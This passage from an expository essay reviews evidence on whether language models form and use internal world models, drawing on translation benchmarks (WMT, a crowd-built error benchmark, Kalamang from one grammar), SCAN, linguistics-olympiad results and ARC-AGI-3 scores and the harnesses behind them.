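| Language models simulating environments | Not tested | Not tested | Largely in the household and science tasks, less in the shop |
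| GPT-4 on seating puzzles | Not tested | Not tested | No |

The taxi networks are a good reason to keep the first and third columns separate. A probe could identify the current junction in more than 90 per cent of cases, even in a network that usually treated two routes to that junction differently. The probe had learned to give the same label to many different patterns of activity, but the network did not respond to those patterns in the same way.

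### What carries over to frontier models

Two findings should also apply to the most capable current models, because they concern what prediction can and cannot guarantee. A transformer trained only to predict the next token can develop an internal model and use it, as Othello-GPT did. A network can also predict almost perfectly without a coherent model, as the taxi networks did.

The size of the failures is much less likely to carry over to frontier models. The orbit network learned only from positions, while a frontier model's training text includes Newton's law and thousands of worked examples, so its difficulty is applying the law to the right cases rather than discovering it. But a language model has to use the same weights for chemistry, cookery and law, while Othello-GPT could devote all its layers to one board. Ordinary text may also resemble championship games more than random ones,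 since people rarely write about pointless actions. Reinforcement learning might partly make up for this by letting a model try bad actions and learn from the results.

Frontier models can also write out intermediate steps or run programs. For a seating puzzle, a model could list all six arrangements and cross out the ones that each statement excludes. It might then pass the test using this written list, whatever its internal activity represented. A fair test would have to measure performance with and without such aids. The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and the researchers examined only their outputs. Only the developer, or someone with the developer's permission, can edit the internal activity of a model whose weights are private.

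A decisive experiment would test all three properties in one frontier model, on a world that its training text cannot contain. Researchers could invent a town with 200 junctions, describe it to the model through accounts of walks, and train a probe to read the walker's location from the model's activity. They would then copy the activity from a walk that ends at the library into a walk that ends at the station. If the model uses one map, its answers about the next turn, the distance to the harbour and the way round a closed bridge should all change to fit the library. If it relies on separate rules, the edit might change its answer about the next turn but not the distance. Finally, the researchers would give the model new routes to the library, check that its answers stayed the same, and repeat everything in larger towns to find the size at which the map fails.

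## Whether current systems use knowledge of the world when they translate

Language models can learn a good deal of structure from their training data, but they may not use it when they translate. Bar-Hillel argued that translators need facts the text leaves out, such as the size of a playpen. Most sentences don't test this, because the usual translation of each word is also the right one. A system's average quality therefore doesn't show how well it translates sentences that depend on such facts, and in 2026 the two look very different.

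### How good machine translation is now

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main annual comparison. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. Research teams submitted 36 of them, and the organisers added the other 24, mostly large language models. The organisers chose recent texts, and for news, social media and speech they used a program to pick documents likely to be hard to translate. Bilingual annotators then scored translations by the best systems in 16 language pairs, along with translations commissioned from professional agencies.

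The table gives average scores out of 100 for six of these pairs.

| Language pair | Human translation | Best machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The human translation came first, or tied for first, in only six of the 15 language pairs that had one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 pairs, and it did about as well as the human translators or better in ten. Scores for different languages are not strictly comparable, because different people gave them. The Maasai scores are so low that neither translation was much use, and the systems often wrote Swahili instead of Maasai.

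Kim, Park and Kim (November 2026), in *REBEAL*, looked back at earlier WMT rounds in which experts had marked and classified every error. A human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. That year, the human translation came second of 15 from Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 from English to Spanish, and the two human translations from English to German came sixth and ninth of 19. Between 19 and 87 per cent of the human translators' passages contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair.

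The 2025 results don't fully support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that human translations are no longer the best available. WMT used the same kind of expert marking for two language pairs that year, and the human translation came first for Japanese to Chinese and tied for first for English to Korean. The outcome evidently depends on the language and on which agency did the human translation, so it is safer to say that the best systems now compete with ordinary professional translation between well-resourced languages.

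The organisers have since changed what they compare. For the October 2026 conference, WMT (2026) planned to have annotators judge several translations of the same passage side by side. It also encouraged translators writing references to start from machine output, and it left many language pairs without a human reference. According to WMT's instructions for a related task, any references are machine translations that people have edited or that a program has selected and reviewed. They therefore can't be used to measure how well a person translates without a machine.

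### What the rankings measure

For most language pairs in 2025, annotators read passages of about 100 words, marked each error as minor or major, and gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. A system's result is its average score across all passages. One wrong noun in an otherwise good paragraph lowers the score by only a few points, so a system can come first even if it regularly fails on sentences that need outside knowledge, as long as such sentences are rare. Bar-Hillel expected them to be rare in scientific writing.

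The scores also depend on who gives them. The correlation between annotators' scores for the same passages ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, and was only 0.23 for Chinese. A researcher who checked the Serbian annotations found invented words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors. When she annotated a sample again, Gemini still scored higher than the human translator, although the human version contained slightly more phrases that she considered exceptionally idiomatic. Literary texts received the highest scores, perhaps because marking errors doesn't penalise a correct but dull translation.

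Automatic scoring is even less reliable. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first by automatic scores in every language pair except one, but did considerably worse when people judged it. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this was because its developers had trained it with similar scoring programs.

Even a good score for a single passage doesn't show how the system produced the translation. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) give an example from WMT's 2026 test that begins "He was enthusiastic today and travelling beautifully". The speaker is evidently talking about a racehorse, though the passage never mentions one. Google Translate used the Czech verb *cestoval*, "made a journey". Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used a verb for running, and the human translator wrote *cválal*, "galloped". An annotator gave Google's version 70 and GPT's 100, but an automatic metric ranked Google's highest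 of the four translations.

The two language models may have inferred that the passage was about a horse, or they may have learned from racing reports that *travelling beautifully* goes with verbs of running, without representing a horse at all. Either process would produce the same Czech sentence, so the example can't show which occurred. Errors can be more informative, especially where a word's usual translation conflicts with the facts.

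### Two nurses and a world record

Zouhar and more than 200 other researchers set out to collect errors of this kind. Their Last Translation Benchmark, in the version that closed on 1 September 2026, has 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Nearly all are short texts, with an average length of 19 words. Each contributor followed the same procedure:

1. The contributor wrote a realistic text and a correct translation of it.
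2. A website showed how up to ten current systems translated the text.
3. The contributor wrote one or more rules, each naming an error that a good translation must avoid.
4. A language model checked every translation against every rule. The contributor could submit the example only if the human translation passed and at most two of the machine translations did.
5. A second person who knew both languages checked that the error mattered and that an expert translator could have avoided it.

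One example, for translation into Czech, is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". English *nurse* can refer to a man or a woman, but the usual Czech word, *sestra*, is feminine. The Czech words for *two* and *new* have to agree with the noun, so a translator has to decide early in the sentence whether the nurses are men. They must be, because they hold a men's record. The human translator wrote *dva noví zdravotníci*, using a masculine noun that means "health workers". This is slightly less precise than *nurse* but gets the gender right.

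Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all chose *sestry*, the plural of *sestra*. All three translated *men's* correctly, but this clue had no effect on the noun, so their Czech sentences describe two women who hold a men's record. The error can't be put down to weak Czech, because an earlier version of Gemini outscored professional translators from English to Czech in 2025.

Critics of language models predict this type of failure. *Sestra* is right for most nurses in most Czech texts, and the systems used it where the facts ruled it out. This probably isn't an isolated case. Kocmi and colleagues report that in specialised tests in 2025, the best systems still had trouble choosing and matching genders in some language pairs.

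One sentence can't show whether a system ever uses such facts, but a pair would be more informative. Suppose the nurses shared the *women's* record instead. A system that always writes *sestry* would be right without using any knowledge about athletics. A system that works out who can hold each record should write *sestry* for the women's record and a masculine noun for the men's. Researchers could build many pairs like this, with firefighters, midwives and chess titles, and count how often the noun changes when it should.

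The same design suits Bar-Hillel's sentence, "The box was in the pen". A correct translation from a current system would be weak evidence by itself, because authors have printed the sentence with its explanation since 1960, and training text almost certainly includes some of these discussions. A system could have learned that this sentence is about a playpen. New sentences about other containers, some with an object that fits in a writing pen and some with one that doesn't, would avoid the problem.

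### How often the models pass

Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 models on 911 of the text examples, chosen partly because they were the hardest. A translation passes only if it satisfies every rule for its example. The table gives results for the human translations and four of the systems. In the first column, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus checks the translations against the rules, and in the second it simply rates their quality out of 100. The last two columns give ratings by 22 bilingual people on a separate sample of 317 examples, first without seeing the rules and then with them.

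| Translation by | Passed all rules (Qwen) | Quality, no rules (Qwen) | Quality, no rules (people) | Quality, with rules (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributor | 99.8% | 81.7 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9% | 87.2 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.8% | 89.7 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 12.6% | 91.6 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Google Translate | 1.6% | 66.0 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

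The pass rates don't measure the average quality of these systems, because contributors looked for sentences that the systems got wrong. If a system mistranslated only one sentence in 200, people could still fill a benchmark with its mistakes. Contributors averaged about ten attempts for each example they could submit. Zouhar and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test and say that it doesn't estimate what a typical user would experience.

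The human pass rate is also high because of how the examples were collected. The same person wrote each translation and its rules, and the website rejected any example whose human translation failed. A fairer comparison would use other professional translators who had not seen the rules. They would probably score much higher than 42 per cent, since a reviewer judged every example to be within an expert's ability, but they would be unlikely to reach 99.8 per cent.

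Selection doesn't explain all of the models' failures, however. Nineteen of the 29 models played no part in choosing the examples, and none of them passed more than 20 per cent with Qwen as the checker, so the examples are hard for language models in general. The choice of checker made little difference for the leading model, Gemini, whose pass rate ranged from 37 to 44 per cent across six checkers.

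When Qwen was asked only to rate quality, it scored Gemini's and GPT's translations above the human ones, and its own highest of all. When it was given a rule that named the error, it marked most of the same translations as failing. It could detect the errors when they were described, but its general ratings didn't reflect them.

Human raters showed a similar pattern. Without the rules, they rated the human translations only about 4 points above Gemini's, and with the rules the gap grew to about 23. The rules may have helped them notice real errors they had missed. The rules may also have led them to care about points they would otherwise have considered minor, and Zouhar's team accepts that annotators and contributors may disagree about what matters. Some of the failures are therefore less serious than a pass-or-fail result suggests, although few readers would excuse the error about the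 two women and the men's record.

### Which difficulties turn on knowledge

Two linguists labelled a subset of the examples by type of difficulty, and a language model then used their categories to label the whole collection. Of the 7,868 labels in the main classification, 2,329, or about 30 per cent, refer to knowledge from outside language. The share of examples may be different, because an example can have several labels.

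| Type of knowledge | Labels | Example from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Things known within a culture | 986 | A Greek phrase telling Charalambos to weep, which means that everything has gone wrong |
| Conventions | 480 | A Korean shopkeeper calling an elderly customer "grandmother" |
| Slang | 453 | A French speaker saying *Tu as tout whippin* for "You're mixing everything up" |
| Named things | 258 | Not illustrated |
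| Internet culture | 152 | A French speaker calling the person they have a crush on *mon pain*, "my bread"; a Japanese term, "impression zombies", for spam accounts that post to attract views |

Most of this is not the kind of knowledge Bar-Hillel had in mind. Someone could know how big boxes and pens are without knowing that *mon pain* means a crush. Understanding slang, internet expressions and forms of address requires knowing how people speak, which a model could learn from patterns of use in text. Failures on them mainly suggest that the expression was rare in the training data, so they are weak evidence about whether the model represents the situation a sentence describes.

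On the other hand, many examples classed as linguistic do require knowledge of the situation. The largest linguistic group, with 948 labels, covers words with several meanings, and "The box was in the pen" would presumably belong there. In one example, an English announcement invites people who are unhappy with a conference's "paper decisions" to submit their paper elsewhere. Most models translated *paper* into German as *Papier*, the material, although academics call such a paper an *Artikel* or simply a *Paper*. A translator would avoid this mistake by knowing what happens at conferences, or just by having seen enough similar announcements in German.

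Another example requires no special facts. The Italian question *Come si dice formaggio in inglese?* asks for the English word for *formaggio*. Most models gave each word its usual equivalent and produced "How do you say cheese in English?", which no longer makes sense because it already contains the answer. To avoid this, a translator has to consider what the speaker is trying to find out and leave *formaggio* in Italian.

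The figure of 30 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how much translation depends on a world model, because it includes many facts about usage and leaves out inferences like the one about the cheese. For this purpose, it would be better to classify each example by whether a well-informed reader could work out the answer from the source text. Such a reader could do so for the nurses and the cheese, but not for *mon pain*, because knowing about bread would not help.

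### What happens when models see the rules

Zouhar and colleagues also gave the models the rules before they translated. The pass rates below are averages over the language models they tested.

| What the model received | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The text alone | 7.2% |
| The text and rules that the model had written itself | 12.9% |
| The text and the rules that people had written | 89.8% |

The models can evidently produce almost all of the required translations. One explanation is that they had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it. Zouhar's team leans towards this view, since the models could meet a text's requirements but were bad at recognising them. The nurses are a plausible example, because a model trained on a large share of the web very likely contains some information about who competes in men's athletics.

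The other explanation is that the rules reveal the answers. Under the rule for the nurses, the translation should not use *sestra*, because the nurses are men. A model that follows this rule doesn't have to infer anything from the record and only needs the vocabulary to find a masculine Czech word for somebody who nurses. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge the problem and mention a rule stating that *babka*, in its context, means a pastry.

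How much a rule gives away depends on what it contains:

- Some rules supply a fact that the model may never have learned, such as the meaning of *mon pain*. Success then shows only that the model can use a glossary.
- Others supply a conclusion that the text already implies, as with the nurses. Success is compatible with unused knowledge but doesn't prove it.
- A few only state a requirement, such as keeping a pun or writing a German sentence without vowels. The model still has to find a solution, so success shows an ability that it had not used before.

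The average of 89.8 per cent combines all of these. Separate figures for each kind would be more useful, because a large improvement on puns would be much better evidence of unused ability than the same improvement on slang.

In the test of the models' own rules, each model first read the text, wrote specific rules for judging a translation of it, and then translated the text with those rules available. This added less than 6 percentage points, which Zouhar's team attributes to the extra reasoning. The gain should have been much larger if the models had needed only a reminder to look for difficulties. Writing the rules poses the same difficulty as translating. To write the rule about the nurses, a model would have to notice that Czech requires a choice of gender and that the record determines it, but a model that noticed this could already have translated the sentence correctly.

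A weaker hint would separate the two explanations better. Before asking for the translation, researchers could ask the model whether the nurses are men or women, without mentioning *sestra* or Czech. If it answered "women" or said that the text didn't specify, it would have failed to make the inference even when asked directly. If it answered "men" and then wrote a masculine noun, the knowledge would have been available but needed prompting. If it answered "men" and still wrote *sestry*, the fact would be available for answering questions but not for choosing words.

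In the nurses example, the systems seem to have had the required knowledge but not used it, because the fact is so common and all three translated *men's* correctly. With regional slang and new internet terms, they more likely lacked the knowledge. Failing to use knowledge is still a limitation, because an internal model, as defined at the start, has to affect what the system produces, and in that translation the fact about men's records didn't change the Czech noun. The leading systems pass some examples that nearly all the others fail, so they may apply such facts more often than older systems do. The benchmark can't confirm this, because a system may also pass by having learned the right expression.

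## How rules and learned models cope with unfamiliar input

A system can translate a sentence correctly just because it learned the right expression from its training text. That can't happen when the word is new or when hardly any text exists in the language. Such cases also show what hand-written rules do best, because a rule about adjectives applies equally well to a new adjective.

### Five kinds of novelty

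Input can be new to a system in several ways, and a system that handles one of them may fail on another.

| What is new | Rule-based translator | Learned translator |
|---|---|---|
| A word | Leaves it untranslated until someone adds a dictionary entry, then handles it in every construction the grammar covers | Guesses from the context and from fragments of the word, and may need examples in several constructions |
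| A combination of known parts | Translates it if the grammar allows it, even if nobody has written it before | Usually translates it well if training included similar combinations |
| A subject area | Keeps its grammar but uses general word senses until someone adds specialised ones | Tends to use the senses that were most common in training |
| A language | Needs a new dictionary, grammar and transfer rules | Needs text in the language, although a large language model can also work from a description in its prompt |
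| A task | Cannot attempt it | A dedicated translation network cannot attempt it, but a large language model can try to follow instructions |

A translation system can mistranslate a familiar word when the subject is new. In French parliamentary debates, *la Chambre* means the House, so a statistical system trained only on those debates might translate *chambre* as "house" even when it means a hotel bedroom. A rule-based system could make a similar mistake if its dictionary listed only "chamber", but a linguist could correct it by adding one entry.

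A rule applies to every word in its class, but not at all to constructions it wasn't written for. The rule that turns "Sam likes to swim" into *Sam schwimmt gern* works for any verb in the dictionary. It does not apply to "Sam is partial to swimming", so without another rule the program has to use a cruder method. A learned system will usually translate both sentences, and its output gets worse gradually as the input becomes less like its training data. But it is hard to predict which inputs a network will treat as similar to that data, because two that look equally unfamiliar to a person can produce very different results.

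### "Jump twice" and "I am daxy"

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of parts that were each learned separately. They invented a small language of commands, called SCAN, in which every command translates into a fixed sequence of actions. For example, "jump left twice" becomes LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP, where LTURN means "turn left". The language has thirteen words, which form 20,910 possible commands. They trained recurrent networks, then the leading design for translation, on some of the commands and tested them on others.

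| What the test commands required | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary new commands, chosen at random | 99.8% |
| Longer sequences of actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combining "turn left" with other words, after seeing it only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combining "jump" with other words, after seeing it only by itself | 1.2% |

The last two tests look alike, but the networks had more evidence about turning left than about jumping. Commands like "walk left" also require a left turn, so that action appeared in many training sequences, while jumping appeared in only one. The network's vectors reflected this difference. Those for "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, where 1 is the maximum, but the nearest vector to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. The network had not grouped jumping with the other actions, so what it had learned about "run twice" did not extend to "jump twice".

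Lake and Baroni accepted that a single command might be too little evidence that "jump" can be used like "walk", so they added some commands combining "jump" with other words to the training data. With eight of these combinations, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3 per cent, and with 32 it reached 88.4 per cent. The improvement was gradual, whereas a grammar rule would apply to every combination as soon as the program had "jump" listed as a verb. Even the successful networks made strange errors. One could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

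The researchers then ran a similar test in translation, training a network on 10,000 short pairs of English and French sentences, plus 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" with the translation *je suis daxiste*. They tested it on eight sentences, such as "You are daxy" and "He is not daxy". These constructions had appeared in training with about 22 other expressions on average, but the network translated only "He is daxy" correctly. It got all eight constructions right with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions in training. A transfer system whose grammar covered these constructions would need only one entry, pairing *daxy* with *daxiste* as an adjective, to translate all eight sentences correctly.

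*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that very simple models could do well on SCAN without generalising in the intended way. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reported that another type of network did better than the recurrent ones, but that its errors followed no pattern, which suggested that it had not fully learned any of the rules.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a transformer could learn to generalise like this if its training required it, an approach they had suggested in the first paper. Each training exercise gave the network a few examples from a new miniature language, then asked it to interpret new combinations. Memorising a word's meaning didn't help, because the meaning changed in the next exercise. The trained network did about as well as people on such exercises and solved the "jump" test, but it still failed when it had to produce longer sequences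 than it had practised. The earlier networks therefore failed on "jump" because of how they were trained, not because networks can't learn to generalise in this way.

Large language models may get some of this practice from ordinary text, where writers often introduce a term and then use it in new sentences. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a language model 14 examples and had it break each command into simpler ones. It scored at least 99 per cent on every version of SCAN, including the longer sequences. But SCAN had been public for years, and the researchers had supplied the strategy in the prompt. A harder test would use a language the model has not seen and leave it to find its own method.

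### Kalamang from one book

Kalamang, spoken in Indonesian Papua, is close to such a language. Almost no Kalamang text is online, but a linguist has published a 500-page grammar and a dictionary of more than 3,000 entries. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used these to create a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model has to translate Kalamang sentences with the materials in its prompt. The method could be useful for many other languages, since *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) notes that 1,904 languages have a detailed grammar of at least 300 pages.

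For comparison, a person who did not speak Kalamang learned from the same materials and took the test. The chrF score measures, from 0 to 100, how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a reference translation. From English into Kalamang, the best model in the original study scored 45.8 and the person 57.0. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole grammar at once, scored 59.1.

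Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, identify several weaknesses in this comparison. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and the person could learn from them while working through them. For Google's study, the same person, who was not fluent, also rated their own translations and the models'. It is therefore safer to say that the model and the learner were at a similar level on an easy test than to say that the model had overtaken people.

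Aycock's team also asked which part of the book had helped. A grammar contains explanations and example sentences with translations. One example in the Kalamang book begins *bal se sor=at na*, which the linguist labels word by word as dog, already, fish, eat. In an explanation, the linguist would say that *at* marks the object of a verb. A reader could also work that out from enough examples, along with the fact that the verb comes after its object.

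The researchers separated the two kinds of material and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model than the one Google had tested. Their scores use a variant of chrF that also counts matching words, so they can't be compared with the scores above.

| What the model received | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| No materials | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
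| A word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The same examples, tidied up and labelled word by word | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but account for most of the gain. Adding the explanations did not improve translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, but only 0.7 higher than the tidied examples. The researchers found that a prompt's score depended closely on how many of the test's words it contained, which could explain the whole book's small advantage. A conventional translation network trained on the examples scored 34.2 into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with all 500 pages.

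This is good evidence that the model made little use of explicit rules when it translated, but it could still have inferred grammar from the examples. The scoring may also understate how much the explanations helped, because a translation with the right words and one wrong ending loses very few points. When the model had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from one with its words shuffled, it did best overall with the examples plus a description of the language's grammatical features, drawn from a database. Grammatical information therefore helped when the task depended on it and the researchers supplied it in a form the model could use.

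### Following thousands of written rules

Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model by now, and a grammar written for linguists is a difficult set of instructions. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, made a cleaner test by inventing pairs of languages and giving models the complete rules, with no example translations. Each rule describes both languages at once. A rule for the verb phrases of English and Japanese, for instance, would be

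verb phrase → ⟨verb + object, object + verb⟩

With this rule and a dictionary, "I open the box" becomes *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*, with the verb last. In the experiment the words were invented too, so they could not have been in the models' training data. Every sentence had a known correct translation, and only an exact match counted.

GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences. It was translating from rules alone, so this result qualifies Aycock and colleagues' conclusion. But accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached several thousand rules, roughly what a human language needs, and dropped noticeably for sentences of more than 20 words. A conventional program given the same grammars would be just as accurate with 5,000 rules as with 50.

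The difficulty seems to lie largely in finding the right word. Changing the word order of the target language made no significant difference, so the models could apply a rule for reordering. They usually erred by choosing the wrong word from the vocabulary, leaving a word untranslated or omitting one. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites a similar result from 2025, in which language models had trouble finding the right rule in a grammar book, although they also struggled to apply complicated rules once they had them. A program that looks up a word in a table either finds it or doesn't, but a language model has to use attention to pick the relevant line out of thousands, and more lines mean more ways to pick the wrong one.

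GPT-5 also did worse when the invented words were in Cyrillic letters than in Latin ones, and worse still in Hebrew letters. When the Hebrew included vowel marks, it got no sentence right at any length. The grammar was the same each time, so a system that only applied the rules would have been unaffected. Petty and colleagues infer that the models are biased towards sequences of characters that were common in training, even when the prompt contains all the information they need.

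These languages were also unusually easy, with no ambiguity and one translation for each word. A real grammar leaves many choices to the translator's judgement, and in that respect Kalamang is harder than any language in this experiment.

### Working out the rules at a linguistics olympiad

The International Linguistics Olympiad poses the opposite problem. Secondary school students get a few sentences in a language they have almost certainly never seen, with translations, and have to find the rules themselves. In an invented example, *tamika* means "the dog sleeps", *tamikalo* "the dogs sleep" and *surika* "the bird sleeps", so "the birds sleep" should be *surikalo*. Real problems involve many more rules, which interact. Contestants also have to state the rules they found, and they get marks for doing so.

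Scores have risen quickly. According to *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025), researchers who built a benchmark from the British olympiad concluded in 2024 that language models still struggled with this kind of reasoning when they could not rely on memory. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, tested 20 models on the 2024 international olympiad problems. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 36.3 points out of 100, which would barely have earned a bronze medal, while the winning contestant scored 79.

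The 2026 test was stricter. For *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) obtained that year's problems before publication, and members of the official jury marked the answers without knowing which model had written them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, which would have placed it fourth among 255 contestants. The lowest score to win gold was 70.0. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. The strongest combination of mid-sized open models scored only 20.3, even though the researchers picked the best of its four answers to each task.

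The results for the two years are not strictly comparable because the problems and the marking differed. But the 2026 answers were also scored by a program that matched them against the official ones, as in the earlier study, and Claude scored 75.1. The gap between the years therefore can't be explained by people marking more strictly or more generously.

Models might have done well because they already knew something about the languages. One of the five, Komnzo, had also appeared in the 2024 olympiad, and all five have short Wikipedia articles. Sánchez's team checked this in two ways. First, they gave nine large models a multiple-choice quiz about the languages. Claude, the best solver, got 69 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 83 per cent but solved far less. Second, they removed the languages' names and the background information from the problems. Claude's score fell by about 3 points, well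 within the margin of error. The only clear drop was for Yélî Dnye, spoken in Papua New Guinea, and it averaged 5.8 points across seven models. Prior knowledge may have helped a little, but it can't explain a gold medal. *Think Fast* (2026) describes another precaution, used in the LingOly-TOO benchmark, where experts disguise the languages so that remembered words are of no use.

The jury found that the models' explanations were often less unified than those of human contestants. Yélî Dnye forms some colour words by doubling another word. Gemini at first reversed this, deriving the names of objects from the colours, but gave the right rule when asked directly in a later question how colour words are formed. In Komnzo, no model identified the sound *a* that marks events in the less recent past, although some contestants did. Gemini also took the stem of the verb for "call" to be *näs*, when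 it is only *s*, and invented a sound change to explain a form that lacks the *n*.

One would expect this from a system that has a partial model of the language and patches it where it fails. But the researchers had asked for a separate explanation of each task, which encouraged inconsistency. A model's explanation may also be a poor guide to how it found the answer, as with the language model that described carrying the 1 when it had added by another method. The answers are better evidence. Even models that could translate from Komnzo into English scored only about 28.5 per cent when translating from English into Komnzo. A reader can understand a sentence while ignoring an ending whose function is unclear, but a writer has to get every ending right, so a partial model fails sooner when writing.

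### Games without instructions

Unlike language problems, which state what the solver has to do, the 135 small video games in ARC-AGI-3 come with no instructions and no stated goal (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, presses one of a few keys or clicks on a square, and sees what changes. Later levels combine rules introduced in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and checked that random key presses would hardly ever complete a level. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level on their first attempt.

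The score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with a reasonably good human player:

score for a level = (human moves / system's moves)²

If the person needed 10 moves to complete a level, a system that needed 20 gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that needed 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a system that matched the person on the first level and completed no others would score 1/15, or 6.7 per cent.

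Scores rose very quickly during 2026. They depend partly on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and determines what the model can carry over between moves.

| Month | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
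| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The 0.50 per cent figure comes from the April version of the Foundation's paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best score at launch as 0.37 per cent, under an earlier scoring rule that compared models with a stronger human player. By either figure, the models of March 2026 made almost no progress beyond the tutorial levels. If Astra finished every level equally efficiently, its score of 62.7 per cent would mean it needed about 26 per cent more moves than the person. It could also have got that score by matching the person on most levels and failing some of the last ones.

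### Why 99.9 per cent is a different measurement

The July results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the harness can affect a model's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning, summarising it when it grew too long, the score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent.

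In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for Astra with the Standard harness, which carries forward any notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter instead uses OpenAI's own features to manage the model's memory. The difference between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent therefore comes from the set-up rather than a better model, and the higher figure cannot be compared with Claude's 30.2 or the launch score of 0.50. An article in EconoTimes (2026) still gave the same two figures for Astra on 28 October.

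This does not invalidate the higher score. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, told OpenAI in July that he objected to harnesses built for the benchmark but not to general settings that any customer can use, provided that companies report the settings and the cost. Human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The 99.9 per cent score may be more relevant for judging what Astra can do with a good memory, but the 62.7 per cent score is fairer for comparing it with other models.

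With a harness of hand-made strategies, designed by researchers who had seen some of the games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The researchers had supplied most of the knowledge of the game it did well on.

### What the rise says about internal models

To finish an unfamiliar game in few moves, a player has to predict what each move will do. Random search takes far too many moves, and the player can't retrieve a solution if the game is really new. The rise is therefore strong evidence that the best systems can now form a usable model of new rules from a little experience. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that such systems will do well only on input close to their training examples.

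It is less clear how new the games were to the systems. The Foundation believes that developers' training data covered its two previous benchmarks, deliberately or not. Gemini 3 once referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, using the benchmark's numbering of colours, although its prompt mentioned neither colours nor the benchmark. A company could also generate huge numbers of games that resemble ARC-AGI-3 and train on them. The private games differ from the public ones to make this harder, but it is impossible to tell from the scores how much such training contributed. Even if it contributed a lot, the system would still have to work out the rules of each private game, as the network in Lake and Baroni's 2023 study did with each new miniature language.

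The scores also don't show where the model of the game is. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its written reasoning, so that text probably contained a good part of what it had worked out. A note such as "the blue square moves until it hits a wall" is an explicit model written by the network, which still had to determine from the grid that the note was true and choose moves that fitted it. Only probes and interventions could show whether the network's internal activity also represents the wall and the square.

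A system can also score highly without a coherent model. The taxi network trained on shortest routes navigated Manhattan almost perfectly until it had to take a detour, and a game-playing system could likewise learn what the winning moves do and little else. Researchers could check this by stopping a game partway and asking the system to predict the results of moves it had no reason to make, such as pushing a block away from the goal. If it predicted these as accurately as the results of the moves it used to win, it would have learned the rules of the game as well as a way of winning it.

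## How each kind of system fails, and whether combining them helps

Every kind of translation system also makes mistakes on ordinary sentences, and the type of mistake affects whether anyone notices it and whether anyone can fix it.

### One German sentence, two failures

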